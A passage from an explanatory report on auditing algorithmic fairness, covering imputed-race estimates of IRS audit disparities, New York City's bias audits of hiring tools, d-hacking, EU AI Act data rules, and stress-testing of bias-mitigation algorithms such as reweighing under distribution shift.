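| All taxpayers | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| EITC claimants | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The evidence is weaker for people who don't claim the EITC. The second covariance for this group was indistinguishable from zero, so the linear estimate may not be an upper limit. After the team weighted the sample to resemble the national population, the group's actual gap was 0.27 points, above the national linear estimate of 0.18.

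Taxpayers who match a voter record may also differ from those who don't, for instance by moving less often, and weighting corrects only for recorded characteristics. The covariances were similar in six other states, so they are probably not peculiar to North Carolina, but this comparison can't show whether they hold for people missing from every voter file.

Errors in the race probabilities add uncertainty that ordinary confidence intervals leave out. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that includes it by resampling both the taxpayers and the data behind the probabilities. This widens the 95% interval around the lower estimate from 0.81–0.82 to 0.73–0.91 points. Both papers describe the widening as slight. It is small compared with the gap between the two estimates, but many times larger than the sampling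 error.

### Bounds without the conditions, and other corrections

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) derives bounds that need neither covariance condition. The bounds allow for every way of combining race and outcome that fits the data, and the same method covers gaps in true positive rates (TPRs). In the example of North and South, the IRS audited 50 people, and any number of them could be Black, from none to all 50, so the gap could be anything from 5 points against Black taxpayers to 5 points in their favour. The real tax data have the same problem because audits are so rare, and Elzayn and colleagues report that these bounds can't establish even the direction of the gap.

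*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) proves that the bracket also holds among people who meet a given condition, provided the covariance conditions hold among those same people. The bracket therefore extends to metrics that depend on outcomes, such as the true positive rate, which is calculated only among people who have the outcome.

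Studies of other uses of estimated race disagree on whether it overstates or understates gaps. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites mortgage studies in which regressions on estimated race found larger gaps than self-reported race did. McCartan and colleagues find that errors in the estimates generally make gaps look smaller. The formulas above allow for either result, since the linear and probabilistic estimators err in opposite directions when both conditions hold. More data won't remove either error, as *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) points out for both weighting by probability and assigning people to groups with a cut-off.

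McCartan and colleagues' method aims to produce a single corrected figure by using surnames as an instrument for race. It cut the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. The method assumes that surnames are related to the outcome only through race, which would be false for tax audits if surnames also reflect income or family circumstances within a racial group.

### What the random audits add

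Each year the IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers, stratified by type of return, to measure how much tax people fail to report. Examiners check these returns almost line by line. Because the sample is random, it shows what audits find among people the IRS would not normally select. Elzayn and colleagues pooled 71,878 of these audits from 2010 to 2014.

They first asked whether Black EITC claimants faced more audits because they underreported more tax. For each racial group and each level of underreporting,

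audit rate at that level = share of audited people at that level × group's audit rate / share of the whole group at that level.

Ordinary audits show what share of a group's audited members underreported a certain amount, and random audits show the share for the whole group. If those shares are 10% and 5%, and the IRS audited 3% of the group, then it audited 6% of the members who underreported that amount. Black claimants tended to underreport more, but the IRS also audited them more often than other claimants at every level of underreporting.

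The team then treated the randomly audited EITC returns as a small population and simulated different ways of choosing 1.45% of them. Some simulations ranked returns by what examiners had found, as if the IRS could know this in advance. Others used predictions from a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The table gives probabilistic estimates of the audit rates.

| Returns ranked by | Black claimants | Other claimants | Underreporting found per year | Staff cost per year |
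|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 2.99% | 1.04% | – | – |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.3 billion | $13 million |
| Overclaimed credits, known | 2.31% | 1.23% | $4.0 billion | $23 million |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.1 billion | $134 million |
| All underreported tax, known | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.9 billion | $99 million |

Changing the target from overclaimed credits to all underreported tax reverses the racial gap in audits. The largest underreported sums come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the EITC, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Black claimants more often claimed a child who didn't meet the rules (27% against 16% of other claimants), which leads to large credit corrections. One likely reason is that fewer Black parents are married, and the rules don't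 let people claim an unmarried partner's child even if they help support them.

The care programme's cost target had a similar effect, but nobody argued that cost was what mattered there. Catching overclaimed credits, by contrast, is a legitimate aim, and it is cheap. An audit costs about $23 for an EITC return without substantial business income and $370 for one with it. But Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress doesn't require the IRS to prioritise overclaimed credits, and that the extra tax found by changing priorities would far exceed the extra cost. In the short term, the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns to make this change.

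A model can also predict whether a return contains an error instead of how large the error is. Predicting whether there was an error above $100 increased the racial gap when the target was all underreported tax, but reduced it when the target was overclaimed credits. Because the effect was inconsistent, this choice doesn't appear to explain the gap in actual audits.

Prediction errors seem to contribute to the gap. Even perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits would produce a gap of 1.1 points, but the gap was 1.7 points under the predictive model and nearly 2 under the IRS. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a taxpayer is related to a child. The father's details are missing for 54% of the children Black claimants list, compared with 37% for other claimants, so the check probably works less well for Black fathers. When the team removed six features strongly associated with race,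 the model found about as much underreporting and the gap shrank substantially.

The IRS's own algorithm is confidential, so these simulations use a stand-in with largely the same inputs and a similar gap. Elzayn and colleagues also acknowledge that examiners miss some underreporting even in the intensive audits of randomly selected taxpayers. This would distort the comparison if they missed more in one racial group.

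### Whether anyone should estimate race

Some people object to officials or companies guessing their race from their name, and laws and rules may limit the practice. New York City, for example, doesn't allow estimated demographics in its bias audits of hiring software. Chen and colleagues explain that US credit card and car loan companies generally may not ask applicants their race, yet must show that they don't discriminate. Regulators have therefore estimated applicants' race, and used the estimates to support a $98 million fine against a car lender. The case was controversial, partly because the method seemed to exaggerate disparities.

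The race estimates are much less reliable for individuals than for averages. In the North Carolina data, a 50% cut-off missed 32% of Black taxpayers, and 35% of the people it labelled Black were not Black. This is a good reason not to use such estimates in decisions about individuals, but the bracket doesn't depend on identifying each person's race correctly.

Researchers can also limit who sees the data. Treasury economists carried out the steps that required taxpayers' names and gave the rest of the team anonymised results. They matched the voter records in a separate, restricted environment and left out information on voting and party. LinkedIn's method in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) also uses probabilities instead of assigning each member a race. Estimating race from neighbourhoods alone would be even less intrusive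 but would give a wider range. Refusing to estimate race would have left the disparity in audits unmeasured, because the selection process did not use race.

### What the IRS changed

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, sent the Senate initial findings from the agency's research into the disparity. By September, the IRS (2023) had told Congress that internal work validated the study's general findings. It had changed how its risk scores use information about where children live, and its tests suggested that this would reduce disparities while finding more tax per dollar spent. The IRS was also piloting two other ways of selecting EITC returns and promised to publish the results. In 2024 Werfel said the agency had acted to "dramatically reduce" the number of EITC audits, according to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*.

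The IRS lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and its capacity to enforce the tax code has declined, according to Williamson and Chen's *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* (2026). Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. The business audits that would narrow the racial gap take more time and expertise, so a smaller staff makes it harder to move towards them.

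*IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, September 2026) reported that audits still fell overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers. Audit rates by income can't show whether the racial gap has narrowed, because Elzayn and colleagues found that the gap persisted among EITC claimants with similar incomes. Measuring the gap again would require estimating race for more recent returns.

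## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City requires bias audits of hiring software but forbids auditors from estimating applicants' race or sex, so applicants who don't report this information are left out of the results. Researchers studying tax audits, by contrast, could estimate race from names and addresses.

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. According to the text in AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021), the employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use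 is a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the law the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms and their publication.

### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. If a résumé score and a recruiter's rating each count for half the decision, the score has no more weight than the rating, so the employer needs no audit.

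For the law to apply, the tool must also be assessing people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), which answers employers' questions, confirms that the law does not cover software that scans a résumé bank, contacts potential candidates or invites applications. If such software shows a vacancy to 5,000 men and 500 women, and a second tool then selects half of the applicants of each sex, the audit covers only the second tool and reports equal selection rates for men and women.

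### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. The result for each category is

impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category.

The rules illustrate this with a sample audit of a tool that screens résumés. These are some of its figures:

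| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

In the sample audit, only the ratio for Native American women is below four-fifths, and the auditor could leave it out. The rules let auditors exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these 17 women make up 0.7%. The auditor would have to justify the exclusion and still publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio. That ratio would mean little, because selecting one more of the 17 women would raise it to 0.90. Excluding small groups avoids such false alarms, but it also means that a small group's ratio may never be reported, however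 low it is.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category scoring above the median of the whole sample. This measure can miss a gap among the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two categories apply, and 500 from each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 150 come from one category and 50 from the other, the ratio of interview rates is 0.33.

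In the rules' sample audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", four of the seven racial categories have ratios below four-fifths. White applicants have the lowest, at 0.58. Local Law 144 would still let the employer use this tool, because it requires no specific action in response to an audit's results, but other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

Because the impact ratio uses no information about who could do the job, it can also fail to show that a tool is much less accurate for one group. Suppose half of the 1,000 applicants in each group are suited to the job. The tool selects 450 suited and 50 unsuited people from one group, and 250 of each from the other. Both selection rates are 50%, but the tool rejects 10% of the suited applicants in the first group and half of those in the second. An employer could not easily check this, since it never sees how rejected applicants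 would have performed.

### Applicants who don't disclose

The auditor must report how many people the tool assessed whose race or sex is unknown, but leaves them out of the calculations. In this invented example, everyone in group A discloses their race and only some of group B do:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, all disclosed | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Group B, disclosed | 600 | 258 | 43% |
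| Group B, not disclosed | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| Group B, everyone | 1,000 | 358 | 35.8% |

The audit reports an impact ratio of 43/50, or 0.86, and notes that 400 people are of unknown race. The true ratio is 35.8/50, or 0.72, which is below the four-fifths threshold. A 95% confidence interval around the reported ratio, roughly 0.77 to 0.96, excludes the true ratio. A gap like this could arise if people who skip the question about race also leave other fields blank and the tool gives them lower scores as a result.

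An outsider who knew that the employer had selected 100 of the 400, but not their groups, could conclude only that B's selection rate was between 0.53 and 1.33 times A's. The rules don't even require the employer to publish how many of the 400 it selected. Leaving out far fewer people can matter too. The sample audit of résumé screening leaves out 250 people of unknown race or sex. If 22 of them were Black and all 22 were rejected, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to just below 0.80.

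An employer that collects no demographic data may use test data, meaning any data that do not come from the tool's actual use. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has set no requirements for test data, so that best practices can develop, and asks only that the summary explain where the data came from. An employer may therefore use made-up applicants whose race is assigned, but not real applicants whose race is estimated. Many employers may lack demographic data, since PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that race and gender data are missing for most job applicants.

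### Pooling employers

Auditors must use historical data, collected while employers were using the tool, unless there is too little for a statistically significant audit. The city has not defined "statistically significant." The data may come from several employers, which need not have been hiring for the same type of job. An employer can rely on an audit of pooled data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

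Pooling data from several employers helps small ones, whose own figures would be mostly noise, but it can hide real gaps. Suppose one employer selects 300 of 500 applicants from group A and 200 of 500 from group B, while another does the reverse. Each has an impact ratio of 0.67. Together they select 500 of 1,000 from each group, a ratio of 1. This could happen if the same tool favours men for warehouse jobs and women for office jobs.

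A gap at one employer can also disappear when that employer is a small part of the pool, and the rules set no minimum contribution. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 25 of 100 from group B, so its own ratio is 0.50. If the pool also includes 4,900 applicants from each group at other companies, and half of each group is selected, the pooled ratio is 0.99.

Pooling can also create a false gap. One employer might select 60% of all applicants and another 20%, with no difference by group at either. If 80% of group A apply to the first employer and 80% of group B to the second, the pooled selection rates are 52% and 28%, a ratio of 0.54. An auditor could detect all of these problems by reporting each employer's ratio beside the pooled one, but the rules don't require this.

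### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because some may not have used hiring software and others may have decided that theirs wasn't covered. An outsider can't tell these cases from violations, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

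Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8, but this is weak evidence about hiring tools in general. An employer that learns of a poor ratio can stop using the tool, or give it less weight so that the law no longer applies, and in either case the public never sees the result. The paper suggests that this discretion may explain the high ratios.

Interviews support this account of employers' discretion. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) spoke to 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and found that most companies considered their tools exempt after lobbying narrowed the definition. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

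The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had examined 32 companies' published audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

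The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the review could not measure how many employers had failed to publish a required one. The city told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had mostly waited for complaints, and applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using.

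The city accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to review audits more closely, with help from its technology office, and to arrange demonstrations of the tools. It declined to look for violations beyond those raised in complaints, to study why there were so few complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations.

Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, a new Research and Analytics Division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The audit itself has not changed. In August 2026 the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still directed employers to the 2021 law and the 2023 rules. A newer law, New York City Council's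 *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), requires research into how such tools affect employees. The federal guidelines from which the city took the impact ratio are no longer in effect, but the city's own rules include the formula.

### Choosing the audit that passes

An employer with three years of data may rely on an audit of its own records or on a pooled one. It may also limit the data to a certain period or region if the summary explains why. The rules do not prohibit it from calculating the ratio several ways before deciding which audit to publish.

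Black, Gillis and Hall, in *D-Hacking* (2024), compare such choices to p-hacking, in which scientists try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result and report only that one. They use "d-hacking", short for discrimination-hacking, to mean selecting a model because it looks fair on a particular sample. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since a developer who tries many models and keeps the fairest will tend to pick one that looked fair partly by luck.

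The size of the problem depends on the sample. Suppose a tool selects 50% of one group and 37.5% of another, a true ratio of 0.75. In a random sample of 200 people from each group, the measured ratio has about a 29% chance of reaching four-fifths. If the employer can draw five independent samples and publish the best, the chance rises to about 82%. An employer's real options overlap, so the advantage would be smaller.

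Black and colleagues tested four types of model on mortgage data from Boston. All were trained to equalise the share of men and women receiving a positive prediction. The researchers divided the data into training and test sets in ten random ways and measured the remaining gap each time, in percentage points:

| Model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on the split that most favoured logistic regression |
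|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |

Logistic regression was by far the least fair model on average, but a developer who reported only the split in the last column could present it as the fairest. On a German credit dataset, its gap averaged 9.2 points but was only 0.8 on its best split. The four models had similar average gaps on that dataset, so choosing logistic regression would have done little harm, but reporting 0.8 would still have greatly understated its gap.

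Results can also depend on where the test data come from, which matters for employers that rely on other companies' records. When the researchers trained and tested the models on data from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, the random forest had the smallest gap, 1.0 points, followed by the support vector machine at 1.1. In a more rural area nearby, the random forest's gap was 5.9 points and the support vector machine's was 2.7. The gap for logistic regression was 8.7 points in Suffolk County and 30.6 in the more rural area.

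US courts have long asked plaintiffs in discrimination cases to show that a disparity is not due to chance. Black and colleagues argue that a company claiming its model is fair should face the same scrutiny. They recommend that developers test fairness on several splits of the data and report confidence intervals, as they often do for accuracy. Companies could also be required to record every analysis they ran, or to register their testing plan in advance. Registration protects less when the data already exist, because a company can look at them before registering.

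Searching for fairer models is still worthwhile. Coston and colleagues' search among equally accurate models found some with much smaller disparities than COMPAS. But the developer needs fresh data to measure the chosen model's disparity, because the data used to choose it will tend to understate that disparity. Local Law 144 removes one opportunity for selective reporting by prescribing the metric, so an employer can't switch to equalized odds when its impact ratio looks bad.

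### What independent sampling changes

A sample chosen by the audited firm may be unrepresentative. If an outside body draws the sample at random, the firm cannot pick a favourable year or applicant pool, and a confidence interval correctly measures chance error.

An independent auditor could also contact the people missing from the calculation. In the example above, the employer already knows whom it selected, so the auditor needs only the race of the 400 who didn't disclose it. Suppose the auditor contacts a random 100 of them, promises not to pass their answers to the employer, and learns that all 100 belong to group B. Nearly all of the 400 must then belong to B, and the corrected ratio is close to 0.72. In practice, some people would refuse again, and if they differed from those who answered, part of the original error would remain.

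Black and colleagues support a different form of independence called "discrimination stress-testing", which comes from research on fair lending. A regulator would run a company's model on a hypothetical population that the company had not seen, much as bank regulators test balance sheets against undisclosed scenarios. This would make it hard to tune a model to the test. Developers can still overfit to a hidden dataset if they submit many models and see the results, so the regulator would have to replace the data regularly or use several datasets.

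A regulator could test every tool on the same population and include the small groups that individual employers rarely see. But the results would show how the tool treats the regulator's imagined applicants, who may differ from a particular company's actual applicants. Neither random sampling nor a hidden test population reveals who never saw the job advertisement, and a random sample of applicants doesn't show who would have done the job well.

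### The EU's rules on data

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the data behind a hiring tool more closely than New York does, but it doesn't prescribe a fairness metric. It classes recruitment software as high-risk, including software that targets job advertisements, which Local Law 144 doesn't cover. Its data rules apply to the provider that develops the system, whereas New York requires the employer, not the vendor, to ensure that an audit takes place.

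Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Providers must also identify gaps in the data that could prevent compliance. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. A provider that tested its tool on the invented applicants above would have reason to investigate the 400 of unknown race, whereas a New York auditor only has to count them. But Article 10 sets no threshold and doesn't require providers to publish selection rates by group, so outsiders would have less to check, and providers would have more freedom to choose a metric that makes their tools look fair.

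EU data protection law generally restricts the use of sensitive data such as race, ethnic origin and health. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They may not give other parties access to the sensitive data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. These safeguards protect applicants but make it harder for an outside auditor to repeat the provider's test. The exception doesn't require applicants to disclose anything, so a provider allowed to use data on race may still not have any.

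Under the 2024 text, these duties would begin to apply to hiring tools on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed letting more companies use sensitive data to look for bias, including companies that deploy AI systems developed by others.

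## Testing bias-mitigation algorithms on a grid of shifted datasets

The EU AI Act requires providers to reduce the biases they find in their data, but it prescribes no method. Researchers have published many bias-mitigation algorithms but tested most of them on the same few datasets. An algorithm that reduces bias in one hospital's records may fail at a hospital with different patients.

Bias-mitigation algorithms intervene at different stages. Pre-processing algorithms change the training data, for example by weighting, resampling or editing records. In-processing algorithms change how the model is trained, often by adding a penalty for differences between groups. Post-processing algorithms leave the model unchanged and adjust its outputs, for example by giving each group its own cut-off. According to *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), post-processing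 algorithms suit models whose inner workings the developer can't see.

### How reweighing works

Reweighing is a pre-processing algorithm that Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy introduced in 2009. It gives each training record a weight that depends only on the person's group, a, and recorded outcome, y:

weight = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y).

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated. The denominator is the share that actually has it. In this invented example, half of 1,000 people belong to group E and half to group F, and 40% of them have the outcome:

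| | Records | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, outcome | 300 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 200 |
| E, no outcome | 200 | 30% | 20% | 1.50 | 300 |
| F, outcome | 100 | 20% | 10% | 2.00 | 200 |
| F, no outcome | 400 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 300 |

The base rates were 60% in E and 20% in F, and after weighting they are 40% in both. Group membership alone no longer helps to predict the outcome, which pushes the model towards demographic parity. But equal selection rates have a price when base rates differ. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, give the minimum:

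error rate in E + error rate in F ≥ |base rate in E − base rate in F|.

This holds because a group's selection rate can differ from its base rate only if the classifier misclassifies some of the group's members. Here the two error rates must add up to at least 40 percentage points. These errors are measured against the recorded outcome, so if label bias created the gap between E and F, some of them may be correct predictions for people whose recorded outcome is wrong.

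### Building the scenarios

Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues, in *Stress-testing Fairness Mitigation Techniques under Distribution Shift using Synthetic Data*, a 2022 workshop paper, designed an automated "auditor" that turns one dataset into many:

1. Count the records in each of the four combinations of group and outcome.
2. Choose a new group share and a new overall base rate, and work out how many records each combination should then have.
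3. Draw that many real records at random from each combination, with replacement, so that the same record can appear several times.
4. Split the new dataset into training and test data, apply the mitigation algorithm, train a model and score it.
5. Repeat for every other pair of group share and base rate on the grid.

The calculation in step 2 uses iterative proportional fitting, which scales the table to match the new group totals, then the new outcome totals, and so on until both fit. Suppose the auditor wants group E to shrink from 50% to 40% of the 1,000 records and the overall base rate to rise from 40% to 50%:

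| | E, outcome | E, no outcome | F, outcome | F, no outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 300 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| Scale groups to 400 and 600 | 240 | 160 | 120 | 480 |
| Scale outcomes to 500 and 500 | 333 | 125 | 167 | 375 |
| Scale groups again | 291 | 109 | 185 | 415 |
| Scale outcomes again | 306 | 104 | 194 | 396 |
| After many rounds | 300 | 100 | 200 | 400 |

The first scaling multiplies E's records by 0.8 and F's by 1.2. That leaves 360 people with the outcome instead of 500, so the second scaling multiplies their records by 500/360 and everyone else's by 500/640. This makes the group totals wrong again, but the error shrinks each time the two scalings are repeated.

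### Where reweighing worked and where it failed

Bhanot and colleagues tried reweighing on two datasets. On MIMIC-III, which contains intensive-care records, the task was to predict whether a patient would die within 30 days of admission, and the groups were Black and white patients. On Adult Income, which contains census data, the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the groups were men and women. The researchers varied the group share and the base rate from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points, which gives 81 scenarios per dataset, with 40,000 records in each. They trained random forests on 70% of the records and tested them on the rest, repeating this ten times with different random seeds. They measured the equalized-odds gap, which is the larger of the differences between groups in FPR and TPR, and counted a gap of up to 0.1 as fair.

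On the hospital data, reweighing produced fair models in most scenarios. It failed in some scenarios with mostly white patients, such as those where 70% of patients survived. When 20% of patients were Black, it generally left a smaller gap than no mitigation, but the gap wasn't reliably below 0.1 when 50% or 70% survived.

Some of the successes were worthless because the models predicted little better than chance. When 10% or 90% of patients survived, the models' balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) was close to 0.5 with or without reweighing. A model that predicts survival for everyone has a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5 and an equalized-odds gap of zero, because it treats both groups identically. In the most extreme scenarios, the ratio of the groups' selection rates was either 1 or undefined, as it would be for a model that selects everyone or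 nobody.

On the income data, reweighing failed in almost every scenario. With equal numbers of women and men, it narrowed the gap when 10% to 70% of people earned $50,000 or less, but usually not to 0.1. When 80% or 90% did, the gap was wider than with no mitigation. In the original data that share is about 76%, close to the point where reweighing stopped helping. Reweighing also lowered balanced accuracy in all nine of these scenarios.

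Reweighing aims at demographic parity, so equalized odds is a harsh test for it, but it mostly failed to equalize selection rates too. Weighting removes the overall link between sex and income in the training data, but men and women still differ in occupation and working hours, and a forest that uses these to predict income will still select them at different rates.

### What proportional fitting can't change

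In the example, the odds of having the outcome were 1.5 in E and 0.25 in F, a ratio of 6. After fitting, the odds are 3 and 0.5, and the ratio is still 6. Each round multiplies the weight of everyone in a group, or everyone with the same outcome, by one number, and these numbers cancel out of the ratio.

The grid therefore has no scenarios in which the link between group and outcome is stronger or weaker than in the original data. In the Adult data, about 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000, so men's odds are about 3.6 times women's in all 81 scenarios. No scenario has equal base rates or a higher base rate for women. The fixed odds ratio also ties the base-rate gap to the overall base rate. With equal numbers of each sex, an overall rate of 50% means 66% for men and 34% for women, but an overall rate of 10% means about 15% and 5%. If an algorithm does worse at 50%, the auditor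 can't tell whether the higher overall rate or the wider gap is the cause.

Reddy, Sharma and colleagues had already varied this link directly in 2021, in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, for which they trained about 3,000 models. One task was to tell even digits from odd ones in images whose red or blue background stood for a protected group. They varied how closely the colour was related to the answer in the training images, but always tested on equal numbers of every combination of colour and answer. As the link grew stronger, the models became more biased, including those trained with mitigation algorithms. The results probably overstate how well the algorithms work, because the researchers reported the best value of each metric across many settings, so one algorithm's accuracy and fairness scores could come from different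 models.

### Why a finished model's error rates don't move

The resampling also leaves the people within each combination unchanged. Patients who died and were Black have the same mix of ages, admission types and other features in every scenario, apart from chance. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that a model's TPR and FPR in each group then stay the same unless somebody retrains it, because each rate covers only people with the same outcome. Equalized odds therefore survives any change in base rates. The selection rate does not, because

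selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR,

where p is the group's base rate. In their synthetic data, the equalized-odds gap stayed at about 0.03 while the gap in selection rates grew from almost nothing to more than 0.2. The PPV also depends on p, as the screening example showed.

The equalized-odds gaps in the 2022 study must therefore vary because Bhanot and colleagues trained new forests for each scenario. When few people have the outcome, a forest learns to flag hardly anyone, and both groups have similar error rates. As the outcome becomes more common, the forest flags more people and the groups' error rates can diverge. They converge again when it flags nearly everyone. This fits the hospital results, where reweighing worked least well towards the middle of the range of outcome rates.

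The study is thus relevant to a hospital that plans to train a new model on its own patients. Bhanot and colleagues also worry about a model built for a mostly white region and used in a mostly Black one, but their experiment doesn't test this because each model's training and test data had the same mix. Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues (2023) addressed this limitation in *Stress-Testing Bias Mitigation Algorithms to Understand Fairness Vulnerabilities* by shifting training and test data at the same time. They named the pipeline the Fairness Auditor and added a Deviation Metric, which measures an algorithm's fairness and accuracy under the shifts. Using the full grid for both training and test data would give 6,561 pairs. *Synthetic data generation and evaluation for fairness* (Bhanot, 2023), a thesis covering this work, reports that the algorithms' results varied between datasets and that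 some shifts increased bias.

Asiaee and Aryan's theorem limits what the extra pairs can add, because shifting the test data alone can change a model's accuracy and its gap in selection rates, but not its true equalized-odds gap.

### Searching for the worst case

A grid can also miss bad scenarios that fall between its points. Bhanot, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Auditing of Machine Learning Models under Compound Shift*, replaced it with an optimisation program that looks for the mix of test records on which a finished random forest does best or worst. The program sets the size of all four combinations freely, so the odds ratio can change too. On the hospital data, it found a scenario with an equalized-odds gap of 0.39 and a balanced accuracy of 0.54. About 64% of one racial group died in that scenario and 14% of the other. (The four published proportions add up to 1.47, so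 the program presumably rescaled them.)

The low balanced accuracy may be a real effect of the mix, because the metric pools the two groups. But the expected equalized-odds gap was the same in every scenario, because the forest was fixed and the program only resampled test records within the four combinations. Any variation in the gap came from which records the program happened to draw, and it drew only 1,500 at a time. Searching 81 such samples for the largest gap will tend to find an unlucky one. This is the reverse of d-hacking, in which a developer reports the luckiest split of the data.

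### Label bias in every scenario

Errors in the original labels carry over to every dataset in the grid. In group B of the screening example, clinicians had missed an illness in one in nine of the people recorded as healthy. If the auditor resamples the group so that 500 people are recorded as ill and 500 as healthy, about 56 of those recorded as healthy will still be ill. The "equal" classifier, whose true FPR was 10%, will then have a measured FPR of about 17.8%. Because the same error appears in all 81 scenarios, an auditor could mistake it for a robust finding.

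The resampling also changes how often the imaginary clinicians miss an illness. They missed half of the ill people in the original group, but only about a tenth (56 of 556) in the new one. An auditor who meant to vary only how common the illness is would have varied the quality of diagnosis as well.

This matters less for the hospital study than for a study based on arrests or diagnoses, because hospitals are unlikely to record a death wrongly. Where labels may be wrong, reweighing could improve a model's true accuracy while appearing to reduce it. Detecting this requires a test that keeps clean labels for scoring.

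### The same record in training and test data

The 2022 study drew its 40,000 records with replacement before splitting them, so copies of the same record could end up in both the training and test data. If a scenario needs as many records from a combination as the source contains, each test record has a 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 50%, chance of having a copy in the training data. The chance rises to 97% if the scenario needs five times as many records as the source contains.

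A random forest can memorise its training records, so these copies would make its error rates look too low. The effect would be strongest in the combinations that the auditor enlarged most, so it could hide a real gap or create a false one. In the extreme hospital scenarios, the balanced accuracy of about 0.5 suggests that the forests memorised little. Balanced accuracy was higher throughout for the income data, so it gives no similar evidence against memorisation there.

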